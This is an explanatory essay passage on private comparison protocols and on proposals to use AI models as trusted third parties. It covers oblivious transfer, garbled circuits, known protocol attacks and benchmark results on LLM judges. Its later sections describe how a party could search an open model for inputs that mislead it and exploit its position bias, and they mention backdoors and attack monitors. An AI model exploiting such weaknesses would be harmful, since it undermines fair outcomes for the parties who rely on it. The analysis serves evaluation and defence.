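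The bank can vouch only for the account it holds. Alice may have debts or money elsewhere, and she can choose which account to use. No third party can vouch for a seller's lowest acceptable price, because only the seller knows it. But the seller can commit to a price before the first run by giving the buyer a hash of it, again combined with a random string. If the circuit checks the seller's input against that hash in every run, the seller can't change the price between runs, though it may have been false from the start.

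### Finding a number from repeated answers

A party who can enter a new number in each run can work out the other's number exactly. Suppose Alice has a whole number from 0 to 15, which happens to be 11.

| Run | Bob enters | Is Alice's number greater? | Remaining possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Yes | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 11 | No | 8 to 11 |
| 3 | 9 | Yes | 10 or 11 |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | 11 |

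Each run halves the range, so k runs leave 2³²⁻ᵏ of the 2³² possible values of a 32-bit number, and 32 runs leave one. At 8.7 kilobytes per comparison, Alice and Bob would exchange only about 280 kilobytes. No strategy is guaranteed to succeed in fewer runs, because 31 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2³¹ values.

Alice also sees the answers, so she could notice what Bob is doing. In the table they are yes, no, yes, yes, which matches 1011, her number in binary. With a 32-bit number, 16 answers in a row would match its digits by chance only once in 65,536 times, but by then Bob has already cut 4.3 billion possibilities to 65,536.

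If Bob gave the same 32 numbers to a perfect trusted third party that announced the correct answer each time, he would learn Alice's number in the same way. The protocol satisfies its security definition in every run, because the simulator also receives the answer.

Alice can refuse more than a few runs. After three runs, a 32-bit number still has about 537 million possible values, but a fortune between 1 and 10 million, in whole millions, has at most two. A strict limit also prevents honest repetition, such as when a seller has lowered the price and wants to try again. And if Alice will compare numbers with anyone who asks, Bob can recruit friends to make the other queries for him.

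Another option is to make the answers unreliable. Alice and Bob each enter two random bits. The circuit XORs their first bits, XORs their second bits, and reverses the answer if both results are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. This takes only one more AND gate. Each answer gives Bob at most 0.19 bits of information, so he needs an average of at least about 170 runs to find a 32-bit number. But an honest party also gets a wrong answer one time in four. Taking the majority of 19 runs would make the answer about 99% reliable, but the extra runs would help a dishonest party just as much.

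Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, measures this protection. It limits how much the probability of an answer can depend on one person's data. Here, either answer is at most three times as likely for one value of Alice's number as for any other. Over k runs, that factor can grow to 3ᵏ, so the noise gives little protection unless the number of runs is limited.

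Alice can also add noise on her own by shifting her number once by a random amount of up to 1 million and using the shifted number in every run. Bob's halving strategy then finds only the shifted number, and the answer can be wrong only if the two fortunes are within 1 million of each other. But Bob still learns her fortune to within 1 million, and she would have to accept more wrong answers to hide more.

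### Faults in the software

Some cryptocurrency wallets had a weakness that resembles Alice's trick of sending Bob a useless label. In these wallets, a company and its customer each hold part of a signing key and use two-party computation to approve payments. *Practical Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading MPC Wallets* (2023), by Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky of the wallet company Fireblocks, showed that one party could send a malformed message that led to a valid signature only if a particular bit of the other's secret had a particular value. The protocol required the honest party to stop permanently after a failed signature, but some programs let it try again, so an attacker could recover the whole key in 256 attempts. Coinbase and ZenGo, two of the affected companies, corrected their software.

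Another fault was the use of fixed-key AES in garbled circuits, which was a practical danger to programs with 80-bit labels. Guo, Katz and colleagues estimated in *Better Concrete Security for Half-Gates Garbling* (2020) that, after about a billion gates, Bob could recover all of Alice's inputs to such a program with about $3,500 of rented computing. They proposed a hash function that uses a different AES key for each gate.

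The definition of Bob's view includes the messages he receives but not how long Alice's computer took to prepare them. In *Time Is Money, Friend!*, Hashemi, Forte and Ganji showed that in several garbled-circuit programs this time depended on Alice's input bits, so an attacker who measured it precisely could recover her input from a single run. Programmers can prevent this by writing code that takes the same time for a 0 as for a 1.

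Sometimes a protocol's security proof is wrong. In 2015, Keller, Orsini and Scholl published an oblivious transfer extension with protection against malicious parties, and several software libraries adopted it. Lawrence Roy found an error in its proof in 2022 and offered a different protocol. Nobody had found a practical attack on the original, and Benjamin Diamond later proved it secure in the limit as the security parameter grows. But his proof gives a concrete guarantee only for security parameters of around 5,000, while programs typically use 128.

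All these faults were specific enough to find and repair because the protocols define exactly what each party should do and the proofs have explicit assumptions.

### What if a hard problem turns out to be easy?

Lindell and Pinkas's proof that the protocol protects Alice and Bob assumes that nobody can break the encryption or the oblivious transfer. The main evidence for this assumption is that many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

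The encrypted tables need only tools like AES, which scramble data without relying on much mathematical structure. In 1989, Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich gave strong evidence that nobody can build oblivious transfer from such tools alone. It normally relies on a mathematical problem with more structure, and somebody may find a shortcut that exploits that structure.

Many programs use an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a public point by a secret number is fast, but recovering the number from the result takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on a typical 256-bit curve with the best published general method.

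A faster way to recover the secret number behind an elliptic-curve point could expose Bob's number to Alice. In the usual oblivious transfer extension, Bob is the sender in the first, computationally intensive transfers. He makes pairs of random keys, and Alice gets one key from each pair. Bob then uses both keys in a pair to mask the list of choices he will make in the later transfers. In a popular elliptic-curve version by Chou and Orlandi, Alice could get both keys if she recovered the secret number behind a point that Bob sends. She could then remove the mask and work out every bit of his number. The same method wouldn't give Bob her number, because this version hides Alice's choices in the first transfers even from somebody with unlimited computing power.

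### The discoveries announced in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other government bodies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, but they planned to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

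Outsiders have tried to work out the details from the government's advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noted that the NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but did not single out RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security researcher Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), similarly took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to treat both RSA and elliptic curves as at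 risk. Prince may simply have been cautious, since large quantum computers would break both anyway.

The most specific figure comes from a rumour, reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), that a new algorithm reduces the work of breaking a 256-bit curve from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵. That would make it roughly nine trillion times easier, but Cook's estimates of the cost of one attack still range from $10 million to $1 billion.

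The government may also have tried to slow this research. The New York Times cited people familiar with the matter who said the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause.

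Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that discoveries won't stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that people gain confidence in cryptography when it withstands attacks. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument against slowing the research is persuasive, but while the methods stay secret, other cryptographers can't judge how much security the affected systems have left.

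### Which parts of a private comparison are affected?

By early December 2026, neither the companies nor the government had said publicly which of two-party computation's assumptions the discoveries affect. If Valsorda is right, the discoveries affect oblivious transfers that use 256-bit curves. Garbled tables made with AES would remain secure, but Alice could still get Bob's number through the transfers. At Cook's prices, learning one millionaire's fortune would rarely be worth the money, though a company might pay that much to learn a rival's bid in a large takeover.

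Anthropic's separate research on lattices, published on November 30, affects a different part of the field. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. The algorithm would be much faster than earlier attacks on large enough problems, but against NIST's current standards it needs vastly more computation than those attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. BitGC's very small garbled circuits also use structured lattices, so their long-term security against quantum computers is now less certain, but this algorithm poses no practical threat to them today.

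Alice and Bob can switch to oblivious transfers that use a larger curve or lattices. They need only about 128 of the slow transfers, so the switch would make a comparison only slightly slower. But it would not protect Bob's number in earlier runs if Alice or an intruder has kept the messages.

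## How would a learned model take the protocol's place?

Shumailov and colleagues call their replacement for the protocol a trusted capable model environment. In their version of the millionaires' problem, Alice and Bob agree on four things before either gives up a number:

- a model, such as Gemma, which Google lets anyone download
- a prompt that tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise, with blanks for the two numbers
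- an input constraint: A and B must be 32-bit integers
- an output constraint: only the words "first" and "second" may leave the system

Alice and Bob each send their number to the environment over an encrypted channel. Ordinary software checks that both are 32-bit integers and fills in the blanks in the prompt. The model generates text from the completed prompt, and another piece of ordinary software releases that text only if it is "first" or "second". If the fortunes are equal, the right answer is "second", so the function is the same as Yao's, with "first" for 1 and "second" for 0.

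The input constraint prevents Bob from giving the model instructions, such as to reveal whether Alice's fortune is odd or even, because he can enter only a number. The output constraint limits what anyone can learn from one run to a single bit. But the software that enforces it checks only the form of the answer, so if the model outputs "first" when Bob is richer, Alice and Bob will both receive that wrong answer.

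### Three required properties

The environment must be stateless, keeping nothing from one run to the next. If it kept Alice's number, a later user might extract it, and if it stored a record of Bob's earlier visits, it might treat him differently. But a stateless environment also can't count Bob's queries, so Alice must count them herself or have separate software do it. Otherwise, he can find her number in 32 runs, just as he could with a protocol.

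The environment must also have explicit information flow control, meaning that the parties fix in advance which data may go where. The parties need some way to verify that the environment is using the agreed model, prompt and constraints.

Finally, the model must be trustworthy and capable, meaning that it can do the task and does it as the parties expect. A protocol has no such requirement, because a circuit for x > y computes that comparison by definition.

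Shumailov and colleagues imagine a setup that would satisfy all three properties, using a chip with an openly available model built into it. Alice and Bob X-ray the chip and compare the image with the blueprints. They put the chip in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, give it memory that they can reliably erase, and switch it off between runs. In January 2025, the researchers considered each property only partly achievable with existing technology.

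### What the proposal assumes

The formal setting comes from cryptography. Parties with private data x₁, …, xₙ want to compute y = F(x₁, …, xₙ) correctly and privately. Shumailov and colleagues define privacy as no party learning any information about an honest party's data. Taken literally, this would rule out any useful answer, since "first" tells Bob that Alice has more than he does. The workable requirement, taken from the ideal world, is that Bob learns nothing beyond the answer. Shumailov and colleagues also want the inputs to stay private even from whoever operates the machine.

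They then assume the following:

- The environment is secure and isolated, with proper checks on inputs and outputs.
- The mechanism that controls the flow of information works correctly, and nobody can tamper with it.
- Somebody has vetted the model, found no known vulnerabilities or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), and confirmed that it does the task acceptably.
- Monitoring tools can stop a run if they detect an attack.

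These assumptions are much closer to the privacy guarantee itself than those behind a garbled circuit. Lindell and Pinkas assumed that the encryption and the oblivious transfer were secure, and had to prove from this that Bob would learn nothing extra. Here, the privacy of the inputs follows almost immediately from the assumption that the environment lets out only what it should. The proposal has no simulator and doesn't explain how to vet a model for unknown backdoors. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, concluded after the first few pages that the proposal was "probably not sound" because he considered some of its assumptions unsafe. Shumailov and colleagues call their guarantees heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones, and they expect side channels, such as the time a run takes, to leak information.

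They also had not settled who would run the machine. One suggestion was a neutral host that all the parties trust, bound by an agreement on data handling and disputes. This would bring back some of the reliance on a person or company that the model was meant to remove. Trusted execution environments would reduce that reliance. But they judged that the protected modes of Nvidia's H100 and H200, two processors widely used for large models, neither kept data in memory confidential nor erased it, so operators would have to isolate the machines and cut the power between runs. The hardware has since improved, and Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for memory and registers, which hold values during a calculation, in its newer Vera Rubin systems. Duddu and He, who built a working system in 2026, complained that the original proposal gave no concrete details for building one.

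### Costs compared with a protocol

Shumailov and colleagues compare their environment with multi-party computation, the general form of two-party computation, as follows.

| | Multi-party computation | Trusted capable model environment |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for trust | Mathematical assumptions, sometimes also that parties don't collude | The model's capability and trustworthiness |
| Communication | Can grow more slowly than the inputs and take a fixed number of rounds | Grows in proportion to the inputs and takes one round |
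| Computation | Depends on the size and depth of the circuit | One run of the model |

For two 32-bit numbers, the model needs less communication. Alice and Bob each send four bytes, plus a little for encryption, and get back one word, whereas the garbled circuit and its oblivious transfers took 8.7 kilobytes. But the model needs far more computation. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and one with 2 billion weights does roughly 4 billion arithmetic operations per token. The prompt and the two numbers come to about 40 tokens, so reading them takes about 160 billion operations, whereas Bob can evaluate the garbled circuit in about 3,000 clock cycles. This difference helps explain why the researchers call the millionaires' problem an unlikely application.

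To show where a model might start to be worth using, they describe two companies that want to know how many customer age ranges they both target. With five ranges, the circuit needs one AND gate for each range and a small adder. They expect the circuit to require a lot of computation as the companies add finer ranges and other attributes, while the model's computation stays about the same. But even with 1,000 ranges, the circuit has only about 2,000 AND gates, so its garbled tables take 64 kilobytes. The model would have to read two lists of 1,000 entries and count the matches without error. Making an exact problem bigger therefore adds little reason to use the model until the circuit is enormous.

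### Schneier's case for the idea

Schneier discussed human trusted third parties in his 1993 book *Applied Cryptography*. He later thought the two parties making a comparison could audit a model's processing and delete the model afterwards. His examples included finding out which of two business plans is riskier and which of two novelists' manuscripts has more sex scenes. A human who read the manuscripts would remember both plots.

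*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) also uses deletion to solve an old problem in economics. An inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In the paper's scheme, an AI agent for each side runs inside a trusted execution environment. The seller's agent reveals the invention, the agents bargain, and if they don't reach a deal, the environment deletes the session. Stephenson and colleagues allow for faults in both the hardware and the agents. They divide the secret among machines from several providers and calculate how valuable it can be before those providers would profit from colluding. They also cap the buyer's budget, which limits the buyer's loss if its agent misjudges the invention.

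Answering a question ordinarily leaves a model's weights unchanged, so a model that anyone can download contains no more about Alice afterwards than it did before. The parties need to erase her number from the context window, the machine's working memory and any logs. Being able to erase the number without deleting the model is an advantage over trusting a friend, whose memories nobody can separate from their judgement, but it depends on the machine running the model.

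Schneier's other argument is that the parties can test the model in their own laboratories, but Bob can also use those tests to find inputs that mislead it. Shumailov and colleagues warn that openly available models let attackers prepare such inputs in advance, although full attestation practically requires open models because the parties have to know what should be running. If the question is which business plan is riskier, Bob can try thousands of wordings on his own copy and submit the one that makes his plan look safest, whereas he would have only one attempt with a human investor. Even if the inputs are numbers, he could search for a value that the model tends to misjudge.

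In October 2025, Google announced a system that used part of the idea, seven months after Schneier had called the whole of it "mostly science fiction". *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a Gemma model inside a trusted execution environment sorts transcripts from users of Google's Recorder app into topics. (Ramage also worked on the original proposal.) Ordinary software then counts the topics and adds noise, so that Google sees only totals protected by differential privacy. The developers can change the prompt freely, because even one designed to single out a user wouldn't reveal their data.

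Companies can already run a model on private data inside attested hardware. But the privacy of Google's totals comes from the counting software and the large number of users, and Alice and Bob are only two people. Under Google's privacy setting, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. To give Alice the same protection in a single comparison, the attested environment would have to return the wrong answer about 27% of the time.

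### Why not use an ordinary program?

Cigaes, a reader of Schneier's post, raised the strongest objection by suggesting a short ordinary program instead of a model. The program needs the same statelessness and flow control, but the third property becomes trivial because both parties can read the program and see that it is correct.

Researchers had already built this. *Using Intel Software Guard Extensions for Efficient Two-Party Secure Function Evaluation*, by Gupta, Mood and colleagues, describes a simple version in which Bob owns the machine. Alice checks its attestation, encrypts her number with a key that only the protected program can use, and sends it. Bob enters his own number, and the program gives them both the result.

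In *Secure Multiparty Computation from SGX*, Portela, Barbosa and colleagues (2017) timed such a system on the millionaires' problem, using Intel's SGX hardware. After preparation, the program took 0.024 milliseconds and a garbled circuit took 0.404. Including preparation, they took 128 and 197 milliseconds. The program also protected against malicious parties, while the garbled circuit protected only against semi-honest ones. Portela and colleagues gave a simulation proof for their system, assuming that the hardware isolates the program and signs only accurate attestations.

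Gupta and colleagues pointed out that parties who use such hardware must trust its maker and everyone in the supply chain, and they knew of no way to sign and verify a physical chip as one can a piece of software. They also warned that a program's running time and the order in which it reads memory can reveal secrets. A comparison of two fixed-length numbers can avoid this by always carrying out the same few steps, but a search through a database needs more extra computation to avoid it. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, trusted hardware and cryptographic protocols are both efficient for simple computations, so the choice between them is likely to depend on security and convenience. Two millionaires can use the program if they trust the hardware and the protocol if they don't, and they don't need a model in either case.

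In partial defence of using a model, Shumailov and colleagues argue that a machine that runs one model with a fixed prompt needs less trust than one that can run any code. That is true, but a machine that can only compare two numbers needs even less. They add that people who can't program could write the prompt in ordinary language. Cigaes granted this, with some sarcasm, but a model could write the program for such people before anyone enters private data, and someone else could check the program. In a small test on graphs, Shumailov and colleagues found that their model did better at writing code for a task than at doing the task itself, and they suggested combining the two.

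The blog post *Artificial Intelligences as Trusted Third Parties (AI as TTPs)* (April 2025) extends the objection to every use of the idea, on the grounds that the proposed environment "seems to be indistinguishable from any other trusted program". This is right about the environment, since a model is a file of numbers and some code that multiplies them, and it needs the same isolation as any other software. But Alice and Bob can read a comparison program and see which function it computes. Nobody can do that with billions of weights, so they have to judge the model by its answers.

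They would accept that disadvantage only for a question that no readable program can answer. A program could count explicit words in the two manuscripts, but it would miss a scene that the author only implies and might count a passage about a medical examination. Nobody has even a rough rule for the riskier business plan. Alice and Bob therefore have three options:

| | Protocol | Trusted program | Trusted model |
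|---|---|---|---|
| What they must write | A circuit | A program | A question in ordinary language |
| What handles both inputs in readable form | Nothing | The isolated machine | The isolated machine |
| What they must trust | Mathematical assumptions and their own computers | The machine and a program they can read | The machine and a model they can only test |

A learned model is worth considering only if nobody can write an exact rule for the comparison. If the two parties can write one, they should choose between the protocol and the program. The program becomes more attractive as the data grow. When Portela and colleagues searched for the common entries in two sets of a million, their program took 0.3 seconds and the garbled circuit took 86 seconds.

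Even then, the model needn't do the whole job. In *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 prototype based partly on the proposal by Shumailov and colleagues, the parties sign a plan that can combine Python code with steps for a model. In one example, an AI company wants to know what share of a user's conversations are about work. The model labels the conversations, and the system releases only the totals. The prototype isn't yet secure, since any visitor can sign in as both parties and see all the data. But the same division of labour would suit the two business plans. A program could compare the debts and the expected revenue, and the model could judge the vague sentence about suppliers.

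## Does the model give the right answer, and can testing show that it will?

In their January 2025 proposal, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether a model could check three-colourings of graphs, a problem with an exact answer. A three-colouring gives each node of a graph one of three colours so that no two connected nodes share a colour. The researchers generated a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 nodes, with a 10% chance of a connection between any two nodes, and showed each one to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with a proposed colouring. They told the model to answer YES if the colouring was correct and NO otherwise, and not to write code.

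The model's accuracy was 35%. When it answered YES, it was right 83% of the time (its precision), but it recognised only 14% of the correct colourings (its recall). These figures imply that about 730 of the thousand colourings were correct and that the model rejected about 630 of them. Answering YES every time would have given 73% for both accuracy and precision. The researchers found the model's 83% precision mildly encouraging, but it is not much better than that.

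The prompt may have added to the errors, because it numbered the colours 1 to 3 but its example used 0, 1 and 2. Still, the task is small. Even the largest graphs average only about 30 connections, and a short program could check the two ends of each. The researchers noticed that the model wrote correct code for the check more often than it did the check correctly itself, and they concluded that the models of the time weren't capable enough for their proposal.

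### How do newer models do on exact problems?

That result is now mainly of historical interest, since Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 Flash several times. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested recent models, set to use little reasoning, on the similar yes-or-no question of whether a path connects two nodes of a real-world graph. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right in 96% of the cases with a path and 78% of those without. GPT-5.6 Luna was right in 32% of the cases with a path and all of those without, so it tended to answer no, much as Gemini 1.5 Flash did. If Alice and Bob used such a model as their third party, its errors would tend to favour whichever of them benefits from a no.

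Some newer models are good at finding flaws in proposed solutions. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 accepted none of the 53 faulty proofs, while DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28.

Finding a solution is usually harder than checking one. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 329 problems, including some about whether a graph can be coloured with a given number of colours. The model had to produce a valid solution or correctly report that none existed. GPT-5.5 solved 66.9% by itself and 80.9% when it could run Python programs. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which ran without extended reasoning, went from 18.5% to 70.5%. These percentages understate performance on ordinary problems because the test included only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

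Models can become much less accurate as the input grows. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older or smaller models on 202 graph tasks. When the models worked in text alone, their average accuracy fell from 66.7% on graphs of 10 nodes to 10.4% on graphs of 10,000. When they wrote a program that read the graph from a file, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 46.3%, mostly because programs ran out of time or memory. But when the model had to copy the graph from the prompt into the program, accuracy on the largest graphs was only 14.2%. So ordinary software should pass Alice's and Bob's data directly to any program the model writes.

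Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found that accuracy often dropped abruptly once a puzzle passed a certain size. They tested models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring. The drop may be partly because small errors accumulate. If a model has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each step right, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) suggests that errors arise when many parts of the input look alike and attention, the mechanism a model uses to pick out the relevant parts, is imprecise. Two companies that asked a model to match 1,000 age ranges would be giving it that kind of input.

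### How often do models compare two numbers correctly?

The millionaires' problem is much easier. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) considered comparing two numbers so nearly solved that they set harder tasks. They asked eight models to find the largest or smallest of two to five numbers, or to say which of several intervals contained a number. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and each model got 500 problems of each kind.

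| Model | Reasoning | Largest or smallest | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 98.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | High | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 100% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | On | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Off | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 99.4% | 76.0% |

Reasoning removed nearly all the errors, but GPT-5 used an average of 585 tokens to find the largest or smallest number, compared with 20 at the minimal setting. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use a calculator but couldn't check whether the closed models used one.

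Accuracy also depends on how the numbers are written. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation. With one number in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time and seven small models between 50% and 70%. Accuracy was lower for longer numbers and for numbers close together. When the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models did no better than chance, and GPT-4.1 was right 75% to 85% of the time.

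Two of the small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always chose the second number, whatever it was. The prompt included one worked example, in which the second number was correct. Reversing the example made Llama-2-7B always choose the first number instead.

The small models' internal activity did contain the information needed to answer correctly. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity, it identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. Training the models further on such comparisons raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also rewarded a clear internal comparison.

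A better-known mistake is calling 9.11 greater than 9.8. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) investigated it in Llama 3.1 8B as a fault that depends on the prompt's format. Alice and Bob can avoid most such errors if the software that checks their inputs also writes both numbers the same way. The 32-bit integers in the original proposal have at most ten digits and no decimal point.

Models add numbers less reliably than they compare them, which matters if Alice's money is in several accounts. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding pairs of numbers of 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without code became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made noticeable errors at 20 digits. GPT-5, which reads digits in groups of three, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro made very few errors when it could run code,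 and those happened when it skipped the code or miscopied the result.

A good model will almost always identify the larger of two whole numbers in the same format, but the ordinary program from the previous section will always do so.

### Does the answer change when the two texts trade places?

Models are less reliable when they compare things by judgement. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models which of two entities ranked higher on a numerical attribute, and separately asked for the numbers. The models often chose the wrong entity even when the numbers they gave pointed to the right one.

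There may be no agreed right answer about which of two business plans is riskier, but Alice and Bob can still test the model by swapping the order of the plans. If its output for the riskier plan is "first" before the swap, it should be "second" after. If it is "first" both times, the two outputs contradict each other.

Models often change their verdict when the order of the two options is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, 1,200 pairs for each model, and then swapped the order. The share of pairs in which a model chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of 1,120 pairs of answers for Gemini 2.5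 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. These models are small or fairly old, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Some of the summaries may also have been equally good, which would have left a model little basis for choosing between them.

A model's choices can be arbitrary without favouring one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 pairs of summaries for which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's choice. In both orders, the model chose whichever summary came second for 794 pairs and whichever came first for one pair. On the same collection, the order affected DeepSeek V4 Flash's choice for only 142 pairs, and that model leaned moderately towards the second summary.

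Alice and Bob also can't assume that a model always favours the same position. GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the first answer it was shown won on 21 of 29 questions. A correction based on one kind of text could therefore make the bias worse on another.

The bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality, according to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and that is when people most need a judge. The review also describes a study of mathematical comparisons in which a word like "more" or "less" in the question steered models towards that same answer. Alice and Bob should therefore also check that "Which plan is riskier?" and "Which plan is safer?" get opposite answers.

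### Why is this unfair?

Random mistakes would harm Alice and Bob equally, but a model that favours one position harms whoever is in the other. Suppose a model chooses whichever plan comes second for 30% of pairs and judges the rest by content. If the plans are equally good on average, it will choose the second plan 65% of the time. A human friend might have the same weakness, but the ideal third party in the cryptographers' definition returns the agreed function of the two inputs, and the answer to "Which plan is riskier?" shouldn't depend on who submitted first.

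This bias is also easy to exploit. Bob can measure it on his own copy of the model and then casually ask for the second position. The model will give them both the same plausible answer, so Alice will have no reason to suspect anything.

They can remove the advantage by running the model in both orders and releasing a winner only if the two runs agree. If the runs disagree, the environment can report a tie or toss a coin. Reporting a tie adds a third possible output, so one comparison can reveal up to 1.6 bits instead of one. Bob also learns from a tie that the model could not clearly separate Alice's plan from his. A coin toss reveals less and treats both parties equally, but at the rates above it would decide between a quarter and half of all cases. Either way, the environment must keep the two runs' separate answers secret.

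Alternatively, the model could score each plan separately and ordinary software could compare the scores, so that neither plan comes first. But the scores can still be somewhat arbitrary. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score texts against a list of criteria and found that the list's order affected the results. Compared with a balanced mix of orders, a single fixed order changed the top-ranked text for 15% to 41% of prompts. Alice and Bob would both face the same list, so this needn't favour either of them, but a different order might have produced a different winner.

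### Can a model's preferences go round in a circle?

A model that compares texts in pairs may prefer Alice's to Bob's, Bob's to Carol's and Carol's to Alice's. Numbers can't form such a cycle, because if Alice has more than Bob and Bob has more than Carol, Alice has more than Carol. When the model's answers form a cycle, no set of scores could produce them, so the model isn't comparing amounts of any single quality such as risk.

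*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo sometimes judged in circles, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This generally happened more often when the models that wrote the answers were close in ability. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more circles. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with little success, and proposes filtering the judge's training data instead. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), models that reasoned step by step before comparing two texts were more accurate but produced more circles. Circles can't occur if the model scores each text separately and the average scores are compared.

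With only two parties and one comparison, no circle can arise. But if three companies bid for a contract and a model compares their offers in pairs, whoever sets the order may be able to choose the winner. Suppose the model's preferences form the circle above. If it compares Alice and Bob first, Alice wins and then loses to Carol, who gets the contract. If it compares Bob and Carol first, Bob wins and then loses to Alice, so Alice gets it. People's preferences can also form circles, so replacing the model with a human judge might not solve the problem.

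### How much can successful tests show?

Alice and Bob can test the model before they rely on it, as Schneier suggested. Suppose it makes an error with probability p on each test, independently of the others. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. GPT-5's perfect score on Kreitner and colleagues' 500 interval problems therefore leaves room for an error rate of up to 0.6%. Gemini 3.1's perfect record on 53 faulty proofs leaves room for about 5.5%. A single error in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

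| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 2⁻⁴⁰, or 1 in 1.1 trillion | 3.3 trillion |

Designers of cryptographic protocols often accept a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰ that a cheating party will succeed. Establishing the same bound on a model's error rate would take more than a century at a thousand tests per second. A company with thousands of processors could do it much faster for a small model and short prompts, but somebody also has to supply the right answers. A program can supply them when the inputs are two numbers, but then Alice and Bob might as well use the program instead of the model. For business plans, people would have to judge each pair, so even 3,000 tests would be a large project. No model would agree with the judges every time. If it agreed on 360 of 400 pairs, its true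 rate of agreement would probably be between 87% and 93%.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A million tests on random pairs of 32-bit numbers would include, on average, fewer than one pair whose numbers are within 1,000 of each other. A model could get every such pair wrong and still pass. Two rivals with similar fortunes would be relying on the model in the cases that the tests had missed, and Yuchi and colleagues found that models make the most errors on close numbers.

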